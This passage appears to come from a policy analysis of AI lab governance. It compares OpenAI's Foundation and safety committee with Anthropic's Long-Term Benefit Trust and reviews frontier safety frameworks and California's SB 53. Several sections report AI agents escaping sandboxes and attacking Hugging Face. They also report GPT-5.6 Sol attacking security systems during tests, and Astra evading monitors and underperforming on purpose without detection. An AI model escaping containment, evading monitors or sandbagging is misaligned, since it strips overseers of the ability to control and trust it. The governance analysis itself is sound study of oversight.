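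Some directors also have personal business interests that a safety pause could affect. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, another director, held shares in Cerebras. A long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for computing power, which gives Cerebras shareholders a reason to oppose it. This conflict of interest does not show that any of them has put money before safety.

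### Who enforces the conditions

The attorneys general can monitor OpenAI, but they can't run it. OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly, though what happens at the meetings is private. The Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

OpenAI's annual report on the mission would help outsiders check whether the nonprofit is in control. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain, and there was no sign of press coverage of it by early December. The coalition wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, how it learned of the 2026 incidents and what staff it has. Answers to these questions could settle much of the uncertainty about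 nonprofit control without a court case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in 2025 that the conditions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. But in November 2026 he sued the company, calling the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed first, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office had opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

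CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with its models' behaviour. The company also objected that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

The lawsuit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. California could use these laws against a developer with no nonprofit, so a win would be stronger evidence about OpenAI's conduct than about whether it kept its restructuring promises. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. Being sued gives the Foundation a reason to take oversight more seriously in future, and also a reason to defend the company's record now, when its job is to examine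 that record critically.

### The planned stock-market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and it is aiming to list in 2027. It had not set a date by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors or to weaken the Foundation's special shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing unchanged.

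OpenAI's need for money may weaken the Foundation more than any change to its legal rights. NTV cites reports that OpenAI will use about $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion in 2027. Its latest funding round had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted. The revenue lost in the three-month delay equals about ten days of this year's cash use, so OpenAI could probably absorb it once. It would be in more trouble if investors concluded that the Foundation would order such delays often. They could decline to invest without making the kind of threat that OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

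In a December memo, Brockman told staff to prepare to work at a listed company. He said revenue would be the most important business metric and most projects should aim for results within about six months. He also told staff to resist any pressure that would "get in the way of the mission" and said the company would keep prioritising safeguards. It isn't clear how staff should follow all these instructions when a safeguard takes longer than expected.

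A few days earlier, OpenAI had published an essay saying that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up humanity's control over its future. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay cited the September pause in training, which OpenAI said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but it doesn't show that the Foundation could force them to. Showing that would require a case where the committee imposed a delay over the objections of the company's managers, and no such case is public.

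## The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release itself, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no known power to do so. It can choose and remove some of the company's directors, who decide what to do about a dangerous model. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and so lose nothing personally if a delay costs billions. Ortutay reports that they vote as a unit with a single special share, which they can't sell and which pays them nothing.

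### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned an early version of the trust in 2021 and created the trust in 2023. It justified the trust by arguing that AI could create exceptionally large externalities. It hoped that directors who answered to the trust would make sure managers checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of caring only about reaching the market first. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business.

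The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped to design the trust. Each step depended on time passing or on the company raising more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, so they could request reports of models escaping their sandboxes. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company or a group of large, long-standing shareholders can go to court. Morley and colleagues don't mention any such right for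 the public.

The design also had a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics disagreed about whether the failsafe was a flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published.

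*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) focuses more on the danger of bodies that nobody can overrule. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board that fought with the company's owner, Unilever. The paper calls the people on such bodies "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. It prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role, according to Fortune (2026). Both criticisms have some force. Trustees offer the public little protection from investors who can dismiss them, but if nobody can dismiss them, they may make bad decisions that nobody can correct.

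### Three seats or four

Press accounts of the November 2026 prospectus differ on how many directors the trust elects. NPR says it appoints four of the seven. Ortutay says it elects three directly and nominates a fourth, whom the company can't appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The difference comes from this fourth director, who is the board's seventh member and can break a tie. Anthropic counts that seat among the trust's, so it can say that the trust elects a majority.

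The trust therefore fills three seats on its own, as it would have at the last stage of the 2023 plan. Because the board has seven members rather than the five in that plan, three seats are no longer a majority.

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's majority, and it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's majority therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block one of the trust's four choices.

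Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders have the deciding vote. A company called Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it. Each founder's stake is worth a little over $20 billion, or about 1% of Anthropic at its $2 trillion debut value, so four founders who together own about 4% of the company can fill three board seats. The founders would keep this power even if they sold their own shares or Anthropic issued new ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

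This gives the founders as a group the kind of protection from investors that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, but no single founder has it. If Dario Amodei wanted to rush a model and four of his co-founders disagreed, they could outvote him.

The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders have "zero voice". That is roughly right for elections if the founders vote together, though ordinary shareholders may matter in a vote on the trust itself.

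The founders' special share ends once most of them have left. The blogger thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. At that point the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover.

### Ending the trust

According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, as they could under the 2023 failsafe, and any one founder can block its removal. But the shareholder vote now needs only a majority instead of a supermajority.

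If that account is complete, it also undercuts the main reason *Ben & Jerry's Risk* gave for preferring Anthropic's structure, which was that investors could dismiss the trustees. Investors now need every founder's permission to do so.

If the founders' special share counts towards the majority, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote when they act together; otherwise they need allies. Founders and employees together own at most about 19% of the company, too little to win a vote in which every share counts equally. But employees also hold Class E shares, which carry extra votes on certain special matters.

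Thezvi and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School think founders and employees together could overcome the trust, which suggests that these extra votes matter. Employees receive them mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes have therefore given up some of their financial interest in the share price, although they may own plenty of other stock.

### When the directors disagree about a model

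Suppose a new model is ready for release, but the three directors the trust elected want to hold it back for three months to finish its safeguards. The founders and the three directors elected with their votes want to release it now, so the seventh director has the deciding vote.

If the seventh director votes for the delay, the board can order it by four votes to three. The founders run the company from day to day, but a board can dismiss a chief executive who defies it. (The trust can't dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit points out.) The founders would gain nothing by replacing their own three directors, who already agree with them, and they have no vote on the trust's three. Their committee can block the trust from removing the seventh director, but nothing in the press accounts suggests that it can remove that director on its own.

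The founders' remaining option is to dissolve the trust. All of them would have to agree, and a listed company needs weeks to call and hold a shareholder vote, so much of the three-month delay would pass before they could overturn it. The threat of dissolution might still influence how the seventh director votes.

If the seventh director votes for release, the company releases the model. Replacing their own three directors would not help the trustees, because those three already voted for the delay. The trustees would need a different seventh director, and the founders' committee can block that change. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees could still resign in protest, which would embarrass a company that advertises their independence.

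The trustees might also want a delay that the directors they elected oppose. They can't tell directors how to vote, so they would have to replace them, and even three new directors would need the seventh director's vote.

Control of the nominating committee could change these outcomes. A board majority can usually decide who sits on its committees. If Anthropic's rules allow this, four directors who agreed on a delay could take control of the committee from the founders and secure the seventh seat. If the rules guarantee the founders a place on the committee, the trust can never be sure of a majority while they remain.

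The founders could also threaten to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A surprise dismissal is harder when founders sit on the board. But four directors could still vote to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did.

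Anthropic's structure protects careful founders from impatient investors better than it protects the public from founders who have become less careful. If the founders want a delay and investors object, the founders' votes protect them even without the trust. The postponement of training that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 fits this pattern, and nothing public suggests that the trust had asked for it.

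All of this assumes that the disagreement reaches the board. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised letting the June test continue, and Anthropic's trustees might never learn of a similar decision at their company. The trustees could ask about such tests under their agreement with Anthropic, but they would have to know what to ask.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion by selling shares privately. NPR calls the listing a record, but the Los Angeles Times puts SpaceX's June listing at about $86 billion, so whether Anthropic raised more seems to depend on whether the private sale is counted.

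The listing made the people who decide about safety very rich. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but each would still keep about $4 billion at the debut price, and the amount that goes to charity also depends on the share price.

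Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Google and Amazon sell it computing power and hold Class N shares, which have no vote in most matters. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix took part in an earlier private funding round, though Augment is a commercial site and not the strongest source. A supplier that owns shares gains from fast growth through both its sales and its stake. Google and Amazon can't outvote the trust, but Anthropic needs their computing power, as OpenAI needed Microsoft's in 2023.

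The supply contracts also make a pause more expensive. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts Anthropic's cloud commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $4 billion to $5 billion a month. Anthropic would still have to pay if it stopped training for a month, though it could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research.

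Anthropic can afford this for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing. The three-month delay in the earlier example, which cost $1.26 billion in revenue, would use up about 1% of that. This supports Dario Amodei's claim on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position makes it easier to do the right thing. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to cut a safeguard short for lack of money.

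### Promises to the public and warnings to investors

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. According to the Los Angeles Times, the prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times but also says the company can't guarantee it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told about the risk of delay. They allow Anthropic to put safety first without requiring it to.

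Other passages suggest that Anthropic will move fast. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The blogger also concludes that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. The six-week postponement of training is some evidence against that conclusion, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to do the same, though six weeks is short.

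Amodei has promised that the company will not bend to business pressure. Two academics, Tallarita and Gadinis, doubt this for different reasons. Tallarita told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a very advanced model, founders and employees could join forces and "neutralize" the trustees' rights. Gadinis points to limits on what the trustees can do even when nobody tries to remove them.

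Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public benefit becomes costly. She told Ortutay that competition, including from Chinese models that refuse fewer requests, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some safeguards. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask the right questions.

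Her last point is a problem even if Amodei is sincere. A founder who believes that humanity is better off with Anthropic in the lead could see a risky release as the responsible choice. Independent trustees are most useful here, because they can disagree with the founders without accusing them of greed. But the promise comes from the founders, and the trust can't make them keep it unless the seventh director agrees.

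### Empty seats and an unknown record

The trust has often been short of trustees. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Their departures left three trustees.

CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that in January 2026 two more of the original trustees left and Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him as one of four trustees, with a fifth yet to be appointed. Judging by these reports, at least one seat appears to have been empty for more than two and a half years.

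The trust also took time to gain influence over the board. As late as July 2026, Asianet Newsable described the trust's majority as still to come. The prospectus now provides for that majority, within the four years Anthropic had promised. But for most of the trust's existence, the directors it elected could not have outvoted the others, even by voting together.

Christiano was also the best-known AI safety researcher among the original trustees. thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former judge and a former central banker should be good at noticing when managers avoid a question. They would need technical help to judge whether a sandbox can contain a new model, and it is unclear whether they have their own staff to provide it.

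Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry where regulators can keep an unsafe product off the market, but neither man is known for work on AI.

There is no public case of the trust changing a safety decision. It may have done so in private, by asking questions or choosing directors who asked them, or the founders may never have proposed anything the trustees opposed. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish a report every year, though Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders only every two years. In future editions, Anthropic could disclose how often the trustees objected to a decision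 and what happened next, without revealing technical secrets.

### Compared with OpenAI's committee

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Trustees with no financial stake | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Can it halt a release? | Only through the directors it elects | Yes |
| Can it choose directors? | Three of seven, plus a seventh with the nominating committee's consent | No, but the Foundation appoints them all |
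| Who can weaken it? | All seven founders with a shareholder majority | The company needs the Foundation's approval to weaken the Foundation's special shares |
| Known effect on safety decisions | None | Two formal requests to delay models, according to its chair |

In a dispute over a single model, OpenAI's committee has the more useful power. It can order a delay without changing the board, while Anthropic's trustees would need four directors to agree with them.

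The trustees are more independent of Anthropic, though, than the OpenAI Foundation is of OpenAI. They don't sit on Anthropic's board and have no money at stake, whereas the Foundation shares most of its directors with OpenAI and depends on the value of its OpenAI shares.

Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's arrangement, which is an advantage, but they could also agree to relax it. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to change the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list shares at a good price. Anthropic has already listed with its trust in place, so it would need a different reason to weaken the trust.

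## Safety frameworks as conditional promises

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust may have to judge a dangerous model when it is nearly ready and the company knows what a delay would cost. With a safety framework, the company makes part of that decision earlier. It names a level of capability before any of its models has reached it, and promises what it will do when one does.

Such a promise costs a company almost nothing unless a model reaches the level before the safeguards are ready. If waiting then costs $420 million a month, as assumed earlier, a company that cares only about money will wait a month only if breaking its promise would cost it more than that in fines and lost customers or staff.

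Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish their own, and twelve companies had done so by late 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the features these frameworks share include a promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are in place.

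### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

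The process has four steps:

1. **Testing.** Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treats the result as the least the model can do. If the result is unclear, it can order slower studies by experts.
2. **Judging the level.** The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
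3. **Choosing safeguards.** At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs them during development too, even if it never plans a release.
4. **Deciding.** The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse it.

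If the safeguards for a High model aren't ready, OpenAI can't release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models when it wrote the framework, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

OpenAI's framework deals with catastrophes, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. But OpenAI did foresee the problem, warning in April 2025 that a model with High cyber skills that could also work alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. That would weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk.

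Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got past the sandboxes. OpenAI had rated one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capability. The framework requires security measures during the development of such models, but it requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour only before large-scale internal deployment. It isn't clear that testing an unreleased model counts as deployment, so OpenAI could have left its monitors off without clearly breaking its promise.

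### Descriptions, promises and duties

Some statements in safety frameworks are promises that a company could break, and others only describe what it does. OpenAI's statement that it is "constantly refining" its practices is a description, and no event could show that OpenAI had broken its word. A commitment to "halt further development" is a promise, because the company would break it by continuing development. A promise becomes a legal duty when a court or regulator can punish the company for breaking it.

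Many statements fall in between. OpenAI "expects" to update its framework before any model reaches Critical, which is closer to a forecast than a promise. Even "sufficiently minimize" leaves OpenAI to decide how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, concluded for a similar reason that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined all twelve frameworks. It found that most companies use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

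Vague wording can be reasonable. Nobody knew in 2025 exactly what a model with Critical cyber skills would be like, so a precise rule might have required the wrong safeguard. But a company can leave the choice of safeguard open and still specify who will decide, by when, and what stops in the meantime.

### Internal use, authority and stopping

The most important questions for containment are whether a framework covers the company's own use of a model, who decides, and whether the company must ever stop. OpenAI's framework covers some internal use, leaves the decision to the chief executive, subject to the board, and requires the company to stop at the Critical capability level.

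Anthropic used to promise a pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. It has been clearer than most companies about who has authority over risk. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive responsible for risk at each company, and only Anthropic described the role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned something similar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were not among them.

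The other three companies' 2025 frameworks differed on stopping development and on internal use. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. xAI set an unusually exact condition for release, that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider could check xAI's condition more easily than the other two companies' commitments, but meeting it would do nothing to contain an agent during a test.

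### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in the aviation and nuclear industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. They give their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with any supporting quotations.

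Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the subject. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest on governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice would earn 75%. Appointing an auditor is easier than measuring the chance that a new model escapes, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

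No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, a company can decide after seeing test results that the remaining risk is tolerable. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. For loss of control over a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had ready.

These scores depend on the criteria, most of which come from earlier work led by one of the paper's authors. A company might reasonably object that AI is too young for the standards of nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a new field. The scores rate what a company has written, and its practice may be better or worse. A developer with excellent sandboxes and a short framework would score badly. Anthropic's 34% predates its 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't describe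 the company's present policy.

Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is harder to get. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

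A zero there means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights and had good reason to keep its security arrangements private. OpenAI's high score has limited value as a forecast, because it came before the containment failures of 2026 and concerned different promises.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to take competitors' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

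The clause allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The argument for such a clause is that a careful company may do harm by stopping alone. Suppose it is racing a careless rival, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The rival would have a 10% chance of causing one if it won. The careful company has a 60% chance of winning, which would fall to 40% if it paused. If its own model carries a 2% risk, the total risk without a pause is 5.2% (60% of 2% plus 40% of 10%). If pausing removed all the risk from its own model, the total would still be 6% (60% of 10%), so the pause would make the world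 slightly less safe.

The result reverses if the careful company's model is more dangerous than the company thinks. If the model's risk is 8% and a pause would cut it to 1%, pausing lowers the total risk from 8.8% to 6.4%. So the argument depends on how much safer the company is than its rival and how much ground it would lose by pausing. Company leaders are poor judges of their relative safety because most of them believe they are the careful ones.

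OpenAI's leaders have already said that their September pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They want common standards so that developers who put safety first do not lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company weaken its safeguards only after another developer has been careless. If every developer adopted exactly this clause and followed it, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards. The usual objection to competitor clauses, that promises bind no one if they all depend on rivals, is therefore too strong for this one. The clause would work like the strategy in the repeated two-company example, where each company stays careful until the other rushes. It would fail if one developer made no promise, since the others could then lower their safeguards to just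 above that developer's level.

Anthropic's new condition is weaker in a close race, when the pressure to cut safeguards is greatest. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two companies in a close race both lack such a lead, so if both had this rule, neither would have to pause, even if both had kept every other promise.

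Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model in November 2026, although its rivals had not agreed to do the same. A company can act more cautiously than its framework requires, but customers, rivals and regulators can't count on it to do so again.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary review, so the conditions of the competitor clause, including the public announcement, don't apply.

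That comparison can lower standards gradually. Suppose models with weak safeguards already on the market create a 5% yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and each new one adds half a percentage point. After six releases the chance is 8%, yet each company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

The comparison with rivals also makes much more sense for misuse than for containment. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, one developer achieves less by refusing them. But an agent that escapes from OpenAI's sandbox can do damage regardless of what other companies have released, so a rival's carelessness gives OpenAI no safety reason to monitor its own agents less. Yet the clause covers all the safeguards for a kind of capability, including those against a model that acts on its own.

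### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI has not publicly invoked its competitor clause. When one of its models first reached the Critical level, the company instead argued that its safeguards were good enough, although its framework still had no standard for that level.

The April 2025 critique had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused only some of its work on the model.

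Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising the framework. On August 28, before any revision appeared, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and began releasing it on September 3.

OpenAI can argue that it did not break its promise to halt, because it had specified the safeguards it needed and put them in place by the time it confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The framework requires only that OpenAI have "specified" the safeguards, not that it publish the missing standard in the framework itself. In August OpenAI listed several safeguards, including isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools.

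On a stricter reading, all further development should have stopped on August 7 until a standard existed. OpenAI had written in May that, out of caution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and the stricter reading applies that practice to Astra. A list of safeguards also falls short of a standard, because it doesn't establish how well each one must work. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra at the moment it needed them.

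On a generous reading, OpenAI probably kept to the letter of its promise, but it defeated much of the promise's purpose. The reason to set a standard in advance is that its writers don't yet have a finished model waiting for release. In August, OpenAI was deciding what would be safe enough while wanting to release Astra.

The safeguards may still have been good. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%.

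But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. It could also underperform on purpose without being detected.

The framework's example of a suitable check for High models is to train a hostile agent and confirm that monitors catch most of its harmful behaviour. A standard for Critical models should presumably be at least as demanding. If OpenAI had published a minimum detection rate before testing Astra, outsiders could have compared the result with it. Instead, they can only accept or reject OpenAI's judgment that the combined safeguards were sufficient, without knowing what would have counted as a failure.

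OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

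By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and from there to release, and it monitored all internal deployments that used tools. These rules would have covered the test behind the July attack much better than the 2025 framework did.

But they describe current practice, and OpenAI can change its practice without breaking a promise. The account of who checks the reviews is also loose: the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at them. There was no public sign of a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. (The company promised in 2025 to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.)

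OpenAI's framework also has no safeguards for a model that reaches Critical in self-improvement, the level at which it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this may be possible within 18 months. The framework gives two signs that a model has reached this level. One is that AI has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. If OpenAI relied on that sign, it would find out only after months of very fast progress that it should have halted. The other sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, could give earlier warning, but only if OpenAI tests for it in time.

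### California's law and the second framework

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The law also covers risks from internal deployment. The state can punish a company for breaking the rules in its framework, although the company largely writes those rules itself.

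The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI earns that in about ten minutes at its late-2026 rate. In the earlier example of a delay costing $420 million a month, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of two hours' delay. Even if a court counted every day as a separate violation, the fines for a month would total about $30 million. The fine alone would not persuade a company to wait. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might cost it far more, particularly with business customers.

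Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could probably show that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but it would be much harder to show that safeguards had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise more vaguely.

Critics think OpenAI responded in this way. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the one that counts under California's law. OpenAI also uses it to show that the company follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework.

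| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with California's law and the EU code |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| At the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
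| Internal deployment | Covered at High (for large-scale use of cyber models) and at Critical | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "will" work with them if it sees a need and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask them |

The most serious difference is that only the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to stop development at the highest cyber level. Both documents define that level in almost the same words, so Astra reached it under both. But OpenAI does not treat the Preparedness Framework as its framework under the law, so California would have trouble fining OpenAI if it did break its promise over Astra.

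On other points the criticism is less convincing. The second document covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation of the public and loss of control as separate risks. The difference over outside experts is also smaller than it looks, because even under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI decides when it needs them.

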